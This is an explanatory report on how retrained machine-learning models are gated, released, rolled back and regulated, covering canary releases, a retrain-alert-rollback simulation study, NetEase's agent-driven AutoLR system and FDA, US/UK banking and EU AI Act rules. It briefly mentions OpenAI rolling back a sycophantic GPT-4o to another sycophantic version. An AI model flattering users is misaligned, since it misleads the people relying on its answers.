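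Reviewers can miss the veto deadline on working days too. If a reviewer reads 70% of the notices in time and recognises 80% of the faulty candidates among them, the veto stops 56% of all faulty candidates (0.7 × 0.8). Under compulsory approval the same reviewer would stop 80%, but every good update would have to wait for approval. Counting only working hours towards the deadline would avoid the weekend problem but make the wait longer.

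Unclear responsibility can weaken a veto further. If the notice goes to five people, each may assume that someone else has read it. Naming one reviewer and a deputy makes clear who should read it, and the software can extend the deadline if neither opens the report. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical security alarms defaults to pausing rather than proceeding.

### Canary release and rollback

In a canary release, the candidate model handles a small share of real traffic while the current model handles the rest. Because both run at the same time and under the same conditions, the operator can tell a fault in the candidate from an outside change, which would affect both models.

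Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments a day, of which 0.2% are fraudulent, and labels take 30 days to arrive. A faulty candidate misses 20 more frauds in every hundred than the incumbent. Over 30 days, a full release would let through 1,200 extra frauds, while a canary with 5% of the traffic would let through 60. If the candidate were better by the same amount, the canary would prevent 60 extra frauds instead of 1,200.

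A canary therefore reduces the harm from bad candidates and the benefit from good ones in the same proportion while it runs. It is most useful when bad candidates are common or very harmful, or when the comparison leads to a better decision. A canary can reveal crashes or a jump in blocked payments within hours, but in this example it takes a month to measure missed fraud.

If the candidate model performs badly, the operator can restore an earlier version. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues' earlier paper on the interviews, engineers describe keeping an old or simpler model ready as a fallback. Some found that filtering out bad outputs worked better than trying to retrain the model to produce the right ones. Both methods keep a service running while someone looks for the cause.

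Restoring the model file alone may not be enough, because Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that a rollback also needs the matching input definitions, calibration settings and data format. For example, if a bank switched from euros to cents for the new model, the old model would misread every payment. A rollback cannot undo decisions that people or other systems have already based on the bad predictions. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend identifying the affected forecasts and issuing corrections.

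The old version may have serious faults of its own. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, restored another sycophantic version. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in credit, healthcare or fraud detection, an automatic rollback can silently restore the model whose known faults prompted the retrain, and they recommend keeping a person in the escalation path in such fields.

### Rules for retraining, alerting and rolling back

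Sadeghian and colleagues turned these responses into a full set of rules, called Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), and tested it in simulations. The software retrains only if three gates pass:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
3. The incumbent's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points from its level before the drift.

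If the drift alarm sounds but there are too few labels or the loss is too small, the software issues an alert and monitors the model more closely for a while. It also issues an alert if accuracy slips or the data look doubtful but the drift alarm hasn't sounded. It can retrain the model later if the missing conditions are met.

Every candidate must then pass a two-stage canary. In the first stage, the candidate handles one case in five until the software has labels for 300 of those cases. In the second, it handles every case until another 600 have labels, while the incumbent makes predictions in the background for comparison. The software rolls back if the candidate does worse than the incumbent by more than a set margin, does worse than always giving the most common answer, or receives data that look corrupted. A stage also fails if its labels take too long to arrive.

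Passing both stages is still not enough to replace the incumbent. The candidate must also satisfy

(c − b) / √(b + c) ≥ 1

where c and b again count the cases that only the candidate or only the incumbent got right. An equally good candidate that differs from the incumbent on some cases passes this test only about one time in six, so the rule strongly favours the incumbent.

After a rollback, the software enters one of two hold states. A poor candidate leads to a soft hold, which blocks retraining for 1,500 cases. The software can end it early if accuracy collapses, enough labels are available and the data are clean. Corrupted data lead to a hard hold, which lasts until 200 cases in a row look clean or for 5,000 cases at most, with no emergency exception.

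### How the study counts costs

Sadeghian and colleagues give each policy a net utility:

U = correct predictions − Cᵣ · Nᵣ − Cₐ · Nₐ − C_b · N_b

Nᵣ, Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of retrains, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the cost of one such action, expressed as a multiple of the cost of one wrong prediction. For a retrain, this multiple is the cost ratio ρ. An alert costs 5% as much as a retrain, and a rollback costs 20% as much.

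On one stream of about 45,000 cases, RAR made five retrains, about 17 alerts and two rollbacks. When the cost ratio ρ is 1, the total penalty for these actions equals about six correct predictions (5 + 0.05 × 17 + 0.2 × 2), out of roughly 31,300. When ρ is 100, it equals about 625. Frequent retraining therefore carries very little penalty when ρ is low.

The researchers compared RAR with six other policies:

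- never retraining
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining and releasing at every drift alarm
- only issuing alerts
- retraining at every drift alarm, with a canary before release
- retraining after an alarm only if the estimated gain exceeded the cost

They used eight public data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect-sensor readings. They made five more by adding drift or corruption to some of these.

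### No policy won everywhere

The results did not support Sadeghian and colleagues' expectation that RAR would never be meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, and would be clearly better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or data were corrupted. With ρ at 1, either scheduled retraining or immediate release after an alarm had the highest average utility on every stream, although other policies tied with the alarm policy on one stream without drift.

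RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat scheduled retraining, immediate release after an alarm and no retraining at the same time, but only within these ranges:

| Stream | Cost ratios at which RAR beat all three |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption and then sudden drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
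| Electricity, with added sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining was a small enough burden that at least one simpler policy did better by retraining more. Above the range, leaving the model alone was better. Four of the other nine streams had no such range, and the results on the remaining five were too inconsistent to establish one.

At the earlier figure of $1,000 per retrain, a range of 41 to 1,013 means each error costs between about $1 and $24. A bank that loses $100 on each mistake would have a cost ratio of 10, which is below all four ranges. The policy that weighed gain against cost beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams when ρ was 10 or less, and on seven even when ρ was 1,000.

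### Why the canary often lowered the score

With ρ at 1, removing the canary from RAR raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams. This also removed rollback, because the software can roll back only during a canary, so the experiment does not separate their effects. On the original forest-cover stream, the canary rejected many candidates that would have helped. RAR made about 61 retrains with the canary and 99 without it, and its utility was 14,242 higher without it, or about 2.5% of all cases.

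The canary also takes time. If the detector reacts quickly, the number of cases from the start of drift to the end of the release process is

L = (τ + 0.7 · W) + (τ + W₁ / 0.2) + (τ + W₂)

where τ is the label delay, W the training window, and W₁ and W₂ the numbers of labelled cases required in the two canary stages. With τ at 800, W at 2,700, W₁ at 300 and W₂ at 600, L is 6,390 cases, and the canary accounts for 3,700 of them. One stream changed every 2,253 cases, so RAR could not finish adapting before the next change.

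RAR did better on an insect-sensor stream with at least 25,497 cases between changes, producing 2,769 more correct predictions than immediate release after an alarm when ρ was 1. The general pattern fits the timing formula, but only seven streams were suitable for checking it, and one favourable result reversed with a different kind of model.

The simulations could understate the value of a canary because they weight every error equally. Wrongly blocking thousands of urgent payments in one release can do more damage than making the same number of errors over a year. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to measure how much harm the canary prevented in each release, but they cancelled that test because some candidates appeared too close to the end of a stream for a fair comparison.

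The best canary settings also varied. Sending candidates 10% of cases instead of 20% raised utility by 12,384 on a stream with corrupted flight data and lowered it by 2,945 on one of the electricity streams. A team would need to test its settings on its own data.

### Corrupted data and hold states

Rollback did not provide the expected protection against subtle data corruption. The researchers altered flight data to evade the first data check. After the corruption began, a poor canary result triggered a rollback in 22 of 30 runs. Even so, RAR's utility was 25,819 lower than that of immediate release after an alarm, a difference of almost 5% of all cases, partly because RAR trained its candidates on fewer labelled cases.

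RAR's hold states worked as intended in the original test but brought no clear benefit. On the electricity stream with corruption and then sudden drift, the hard hold ended 150 cases before the drift. A version with a fixed hold of 5,000 cases could also retrain by then, and it achieved almost the same utility. The researchers therefore built another stream, in which real drift followed the corruption after only a short clean period. In all 30 runs on this stream, the fixed hold was still blocking retraining when the drift began, while RAR's hard hold ended 146 cases before the drift. RAR's overall accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the version with the fixed hold. If the drift had started 200 cases earlier, both versions would still have been on hold.

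RAR did avoid many early retrains. On the electricity stream with added sudden drift, it retrained twice on average before that drift, while the alarm policy retrained 17 times. Some of those 17 retrains may have been useful because the original data also changed over time. If an organisation requires approval for every candidate, RAR would give reviewers up to 15 fewer candidates to review, a benefit that the utility formula does not count.

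### When nobody answers the alert

An alert in these simulations only adds a cost and makes the software monitor the model more closely; no person receives it. A real engineer might repair a broken data feed, order a retrain that the gates had blocked, or make a wrong decision. The study therefore cannot show whether escalating a problem to a person works better than leaving it to software. Sadeghian and colleagues also planned to test RAR without alerts but did not run that experiment.

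Alerts can outnumber useful interventions. Under sudden, gradual and recurring drift, RAR issued between four and seven alerts for every retrain. At a cost ratio of 1, each alert counted one-twentieth as much as a wrong prediction. That weight is very low if an engineer has to spend half an hour investigating each alert.

The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described alert fatigue as a common frustration. To see how it develops, suppose a team monitors ten inputs for each of 30 models, and every daily test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The team would get about three false alarms a day, or 90 a month. If one real fault occurs that month and causes one alarm, only one alarm in 91 is genuine. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about nine false alarms a month, but the tests might then miss smaller faults.

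The person who responds may also lack the information to find the cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* reviewed 94 sources and found that software handled much of the detection and reporting, while people still did much of the investigation and response. No source covered an entire system, from incoming data to the decisions made with the predictions. An engineer may see that a fraud model is blocking more payments without knowing that another department changed a merchant code that morning.

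An on-call engineer can sometimes restore the last approved version and leave the diagnosis to the model's usual team. This works for a bad release but not for real drift, because the older version may be even less suitable. The alert should therefore include the latest data changes and release history, and name someone who knows the model. The review concludes that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities and escalation procedures as well as accurate detection.

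There is little evidence about how well such systems work in practice. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

### Agents run experiments and engineers choose launches

*AutoLR* describes a shared arrangement in everyday use at the Chinese internet company NetEase for improving the recommendation models in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. The system changes the models' design and code, which goes further than retraining them on newer data. AI agents search for ideas, debate them and write the code. Fixed software then trains the candidates, scores them and selects which changes to keep for further experiments.

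Engineers set the goals, the tests and the limits on what the agents may change, and choose which candidates to A/B test on users. A meeting called Launch Review then decides whether a candidate should serve all users. The engineers spend less time running experiments and more time setting priorities, checking evidence and dealing with unclear failures.

The system completed 1,586 evaluations over several months. Nine Launch Reviews reported gains, and eight of them reported increases in total viewing time of 1.01% to 1.73%. The results omit confidence intervals and the number of candidates that engineers tested and rejected, so they do not show how often the agents produced a useful change.

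The failures included impractical ideas, code changes that had no effect, timeouts and crashed training runs. The software retries temporary infrastructure faults a limited number of times, but it does not rerun broken code unchanged. Ideas based on false assumptions go back to the agents. This sorting spares engineers from handling many routine failures, although the records are not sufficient to calculate a reliable failure rate.

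### When one lucky result becomes the baseline

The automatic part of the process has a weakness that the paper calls the "KEEP ratchet". If a candidate's offline score beats the current experimental version's by a set amount, the software keeps the change and builds later experiments on it. A single run can be enough, and training and testing involve some randomness, so a useless change may pass by luck.

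The threshold in the paper's analysis was 0.001, while the middle half of all score changes spanned about 0.0012. The software could raise the threshold to allow for random variation, but this feature was off in the configuration the paper examined. The system kept about 4% of changes for one part of the app and 5% for the other, or roughly 70 changes in total.

If every change were useless and the measured differences varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.0006, about 4.8% of the changes, or 76 out of 1,586, would still exceed the threshold. The number of accepted changes is therefore poor evidence of progress. The paper does not measure the random variation, so the changes NetEase kept may still have been useful.

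If each successful experiment were repeated, a useless change would have to pass two independent comparisons. Its chance of acceptance would fall to about 0.23%, and only about four of the 1,586 would be accepted. Each comparison would need a new run of the baseline as well as the candidate, because reusing one unlucky baseline score could make the candidate look good both times. Only the candidates that passed the first comparison would need a second, so the repeats would add little computation.

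*AutoLR* recommends such repeat tests and keeping the old baseline when the amount of random variation is unknown. Promising candidates could be stored without affecting later experiments. The paper proposes these measures but has not tested them.

Human decisions before launch limit the danger to users, because a model with a lucky offline result cannot go live until engineers select it, test it online and approve it at Launch Review. However, NetEase did not keep complete records linking each offline experiment to its online test and launch, so engineers cannot reliably check which offline gains lasted, or use past launches to set a better threshold.

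## What regulators require in medicine, banking and the European Union

NetEase chose which decisions to leave to engineers. A company that sells medical software or lends money has less freedom, because regulators expect someone to check a model before it affects patients or customers. The rules differ on whether that check must cover every retrained version or can cover the retraining procedure instead.

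### Medicine: permission in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally judged a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer generally has to make a further submission to change a device already on the market. This approach is poorly suited to a model that needs retraining every few months.

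Since December 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers ask in advance for permission to change a device, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. FDA reviews it together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. The plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

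FDA set out its recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued a new edition under the same title in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the new edition, describes the same three-part plan, decision flowchart and six worked scenarios as the 2024 text. The guidance is not binding, but FDA expects a manufacturer to follow its own plan once the agency has authorised it.

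The FDA calls a modification automatic if software puts it into effect by itself, as in fully automated retraining, and manual if it involves steps that need a person's input, action, review or decision. "Manual" covers everything from a committee studying each candidate for weeks to a technician installing a file that software has trained and tested, so the label is little evidence that anyone has judged the new version.

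Separate quality rules partly fill this gap by requiring manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design and record the approval, even when a plan covers the change. The guidance does not explain how this would work for a device that updates itself continuously. Presumably the manufacturer would approve the updating procedure and its limits beforehand.

### The three parts of a plan

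The **description of modifications** lists the intended changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on newer data to improve accuracy, supporting another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device's intended use must stay the same. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates are automatic or manual, and whether all hospitals will receive the same version.

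The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Retraining might start on a schedule, after drift, or when enough new data have accumulated. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the current version, which helps prevent bio-creep. The protocol also covers monitoring after release and, where applicable, the conditions for a rollback.

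If a version fails its tests and the problem cannot be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the version out of service. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. FDA also asks what will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse.

The **impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then does the same for all the changes together. For example, retraining a skin-cancer model to be more sensitive and extending it to cheaper cameras might each be safe alone, but together produce too many false alarms.

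### A patient monitor that raises too many alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that analyses signals such as heart activity, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained version must produce a statistically significant fall in false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

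FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of episodes, the margin is three percentage points, and the retrained version detects 89.5%. If the two versions disagree on 6% of 1,000 test episodes, the standard error of the difference is about

√(0.06 / 1,000) = 0.0077

or 0.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.0. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the version passes if false alarms have also fallen. With only 100 test episodes, the interval would extend to a loss of 5.3 points and the same version would fail. A manufacturer therefore needs plenty of test cases to benefit from its plan.

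When a version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases it. Nobody at FDA reviews the version first.

In another scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add early prediction to the device's stated uses. The plan did not mention this use and has no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission. A plan speeds up only the improvements that the manufacturer foresaw, even though early warnings might help patients more than fewer false alarms would.

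### Changes outside the plan

A planned change can also need a new submission if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its software for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answers) from the one in the protocol. FDA would then require a new submission.

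For changes the plan does not mention, the manufacturer follows FDA's ordinary rules, under which minor changes may need no submission. Breaking an authorised plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change, but a change to the plan itself generally needs FDA's review.

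These rules favour caution when a protocol no longer suits current conditions. If the agreed test data have become outdated, the manufacturer cannot replace the test with a better one unless the protocol already allows for new data. Otherwise, it has to keep the current model in service while it applies for permission, and patients bear any loss from the model being out of date.

### Do any devices retrain themselves?

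The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but regards them as more complex. It suggests manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. For a survival model like the one from New York, a boundary could let the software recalibrate its predictions within set limits but not retrain the rest of the model. The FDA's decision would depend on the device's risks and benefits, the proposed changes, and the agency's experience with such plans.

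*AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation and that even changes within an authorised plan go through controlled validation. It counts more than 1,500 authorised machine-learning devices by June 2026. The examples in FDA's guidance are all hypothetical, and the guidance names no authorised device that updates itself. Such devices are probably rare, if any exist.

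Most manufacturers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which covers a research letter by Dabek and colleagues. They examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity". The low use does not show that the plans work badly, since some manufacturers may not intend to retrain their models and FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024.

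Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated model had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so this was a controlled update rather than continuous learning.

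A hospital can add its own check before it uses a new version everywhere. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) considers FDA's plans compatible with limited initial deployments and local readiness checks, especially where performance depends on a site's equipment. FDA also asks manufacturers whether users can read the new labelling before an update and decline the update. A hospital that declines keeps the old version's errors, so it needs to know what the update would improve as well as what could go wrong.

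### US banks set their own level of checking

The main US document for banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Three federal agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, in force since 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that sets credit limits for millions of customers needs rigorous oversight. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important.

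Validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. It generally takes place before the model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation, it should tell those affected about the limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. After first use, the timing and depth of validation depend partly on how often and how much the model changes.

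The guidance does not state whether every retrained version needs validation. If a bank retrains its fraud model every night and a full validation takes three weeks, the bank will have produced 21 newer versions by the time the validators finish. It could reasonably validate the retraining procedure in depth, check each night's candidate automatically and call in the validators when a result falls outside set limits. Or it could retrain less often. The guidance allows either, but the bank has to judge which suits the risk.

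Whichever it chooses, the agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. These experts need technical knowledge, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to bring about changes. A reviewer's formal sign-off is therefore not enough if managers routinely overrule the reviewer. OpenAI's testers lacked the necessary influence when they had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

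However, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if the bank's poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI (models that produce content such as text) and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. It still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. In a system like SIFT, a language model labels the data used to train a small document classifier. If a bank used such a system, the guidance might cover the classifier but not the language model, even though a fault in the labels would affect every later version of the classifier. The agencies leave it to the bank to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes.

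The exclusion may be temporary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and the other two agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### The UK rules for banks

The UK equivalent is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Coverage does not depend on a bank's total assets, whereas in the United States it largely does.

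The document has five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk. Like the US guidance, it allows firms to treat models in proportion to their risk. Under the document, each firm should make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework. This makes it clearer who is accountable for an automatic retraining system, but that person will rarely see individual candidate models.

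SS1/23 applies to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology, and has no general exclusion for generative AI. Its Principle 3.3 addresses models that recalibrate dynamically, adjusting their own parameters as new data arrive. SR 26-2 mentions recalibration mainly as something a bank may do when a model's performance deviates from expectations, and has no separate rules for models that recalibrate continuously.

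Each adjustment to such a model may be too small to look like a new version, so a bank also needs to compare the model with a fixed earlier version, as with Composer's edit rate.

### The EU AI Act and planned changes

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. Before selling one or putting it into service, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body takes part in the assessment of some systems, but providers assess others themselves, including most credit-scoring systems.

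Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

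Suppose a bank plans to retrain its credit-scoring model every month on the latest loans, using the same inputs, tests and limits. If the initial assessment covered this procedure, the monthly versions should not need new assessments. If the bank starts using the scores to select job applicants, it needs a new assessment because the intended purpose has changed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the initial description has to be, and that its concept of substantial modification has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law. The paper considers the FDA's plans the most developed model outside the EU. A manufacturer that sells in both markets could reuse much of its FDA plan, but US approval would not settle whether the plan is detailed enough for the EU.

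Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. A lender whose model learns only from the loans it approved would have to consider this risk. It could approve a few loans at random, as described earlier, but the Act does not prescribe a particular remedy.

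Article 14 requires human oversight of a system while it is in use, but not of its retraining. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it. A loan officer who can overrule a score meets part of this requirement, even without knowing that a new version of the model has been deployed.

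The fraud model from the first section would probably be exempt from these duties, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

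### Versions or procedures

The regimes ask people to approve different things:

| Regime | Approval before first use | Approval of a routine retrain | What leads to a fresh assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, without a plan | FDA authorises the device | FDA, if the change is significant | Each significant change |
| FDA, with a plan | FDA authorises the device and the plan | The manufacturer, under its quality rules | A significant change outside the plan or its protocol |
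| US banks (SR 26-2) | The bank generally validates the model | The bank decides what is needed | The bank's judgement of materiality and changes |
| UK banks (SS1/23) | The bank, with independent validation | The bank, under the framework that a senior manager oversees | The bank's own policy, in line with the principles |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | No separate approval under Article 43(4) if the change was planned | A substantial modification |

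None of these regimes requires a regulator to approve every routine retrain. In medicine and the EU, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing its updates in advance. The banking documents give firms more discretion, so one bank may have a committee approve each version while another approves only the retraining pipeline.

### The case for approving procedures

The main argument is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could become a bottleneck that keeps improvements from patients. If an update to the patient monitor would prevent one missed episode a day across all hospitals, a five-month wait for approval of a new submission would mean about 150 more missed episodes. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* makes the related argument that approving a fixed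 version assumes the system will not change, while machine-learning models change with new data.

Approving a procedure can also make better use of experts' time. A reviewer who spends three weeks on a protocol can question the source of the labels, the choice of subgroups and the size of the test set. If the same three weeks have to cover 12 monthly candidate models, each gets little more than a day, and the reviewer will probably spend most of it reading a dashboard.

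An approved procedure can also make the pass marks legally binding. A company that has already announced an update may find it hard to reject a version that narrowly fails, but under a plan approved by the FDA, releasing that version could make the device illegal to sell.

For a model that learns online, the only practical alternative to approving the procedure is to forbid continuous updates.

### The case against

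A flaw in an approved update plan affects every model version produced under it. In the earlier hospital example, where treatment hid patients' risk, a plan that relied on the latest recorded outcomes would have allowed one harmful update after another. A plan can be safe to follow automatically only if it accounts for how predictions change outcomes.

Repeated approval gives people more opportunities to notice such a flaw. Suppose one thorough review of a procedure has a 60% chance of finding it, while each monthly review has a 20% chance. If the monthly reviews were independent, the chance of finding the flaw within a year would be 93% (1 − 0.8¹²). But a reviewer who sees the same dashboard every month tends to miss the same things. Even if the reviews were independent, an average of four flawed versions would go live before the reviewer stopped one.

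Monitoring could find the flaw sooner, but official reporting systems may not. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because that is not a reportable event. The manufacturer or the hospital has to look for the decline, which requires recent cases with reliable labels.

When a regulator approves a version, the evidence also concerns the model people will actually use, an advantage that no plan can fully replace. Ardic and Dinc note that locked models make evidence easier to interpret, but that controlled updates may be necessary to maintain performance as data change. When FDA authorises a plan, most of the versions it covers do not exist yet, so the agency has to judge whether a bad version would fail the tests. A bad version could pass if the test set is small or outdated.

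It is also difficult to decide how much a plan should allow. A plan that allows only one kind of retraining will often be useless when conditions change, but one that allows the manufacturer to "improve performance using new data" could permit almost anything. FDA prefers plans that cover a few specific changes, which limits the risk of overly broad plans but gives manufacturers less reason to write one. The AI Act leaves more uncertainty, because a provider that assesses its own system also describes the changes that will need no new assessment.

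A procedure can become outdated just as a model can. The FDA guidance sets no expiry date for a plan, and the agency does not intend to re-review changes that a manufacturer made under one. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert analysis every couple of years, which would address this problem. Article 44 of the AI Act does something similar for systems that need a certificate from an outside body, because it limits these certificates to at most four or five years. A bank that assesses its own credit-scoring model has no such certificate to renew.

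## Comparing the arrangements on one scale

Regulators let many firms choose between approving every model version and approving the retraining procedure. To choose well, a firm has to compare the harm from bad releases with the harm from late ones, and include the cost of reviewers. Established risk frameworks help firms list these harms, but none ranks human approval against automation. A firm can make that comparison for a particular model with a short calculation, if it can estimate a few quantities.

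### What the established frameworks score

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the late 1940s. A team lists the ways a process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number. A team could rate two arrangements for retraining like this:

| Failure | Fully automated | Human approval |
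|---|---|---|
| A harmful version goes live | 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 |
| A needed update arrives late | 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 | 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 |
| Total | 207 | 186 |

Human approval looks better with these ratings, but if the team rates the severity of a late update at 5 instead of 3, automation looks better, with a total of 237 against 256. The ratings are ranks, so a 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 3, and neither the products nor their sum measures harm. FMEA is useful for finding failures that nobody had considered, but it is a poor way to settle a close comparison.

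The ML Test Score, which Breck and colleagues at Google published in 2017, rates how ready a machine-learning system is for live use. It has 28 tests in four areas (data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring). A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals. Some tests check whether the team knows the effect of an outdated model, uses canary releases and can roll back. A team can earn full marks whether or not a person approves each release.

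The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A bank that accepts one bad release a year and a hospital that accepts none could both follow the framework and choose opposite arrangements.

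NIST also points out that judging software that replaces a human decision requires a baseline, which is hard to establish because people and software do the task differently. If a bank has never measured how many bad candidate models its reviewers catch, it can't tell whether an automatic release gate catches more or fewer.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes that organisations should aim for. They should document the financial and other harm that the model's errors cause, and estimate the likelihood and size of each impact. They should also assess their process for human oversight and involve experts who did not develop the system. These outcomes cover what a comparison should include, but they are not a checklist and do not produce a score. NIST is revising the framework.

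Two international standards from 2023 have a similar limitation. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on identifying, analysing and treating AI risks. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify compliance. NIST has matched parts of its own framework to clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but a company could have such a process under any of the arrangements.

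In more recent work at NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected problems from three workshops and 87 papers, mainly with generative AI in mind. They sorted monitoring into six categories, such as whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure, but did not score them. Workshop participants had no systematic way to compare models, no agreed baselines, and no thresholds for deciding when a change in performance should lead to action. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

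### Few studies test the human part

The literature review by Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap. Of its 44 studies, 34 covered deployment and 30 covered monitoring, but only one covered data labelling, although wrong labels can lead both a gate and a reviewer to the wrong decision. Many of the studies acknowledged the need for human review, but fewer offered a concrete way to assign responsibility, build people's decisions into the release process, or evaluate how well people and software work together.

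Some designs match the checks to the risk, for example by requiring fairness tests and human approval for a high-risk model and lighter checks for a low-risk one. Nirujan and colleagues recommend moving towards such "selective human oversight", but note that researchers have not settled when software should refer a case to a person, which cases should come first, who should review them or how to resolve disagreements. They also call for long-term studies of what these safeguards cost and how reliable they are in production.

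### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a release gate tests every candidate, and a firm is deciding whether a person should also review those that pass. The answer depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that a candidate is harmful.
- g is the chance that the gate misses a harmful candidate.
- h is the chance that the reviewer misses a harmful candidate that the gate has already missed.
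- L is the loss from releasing a harmful candidate instead of keeping the incumbent.

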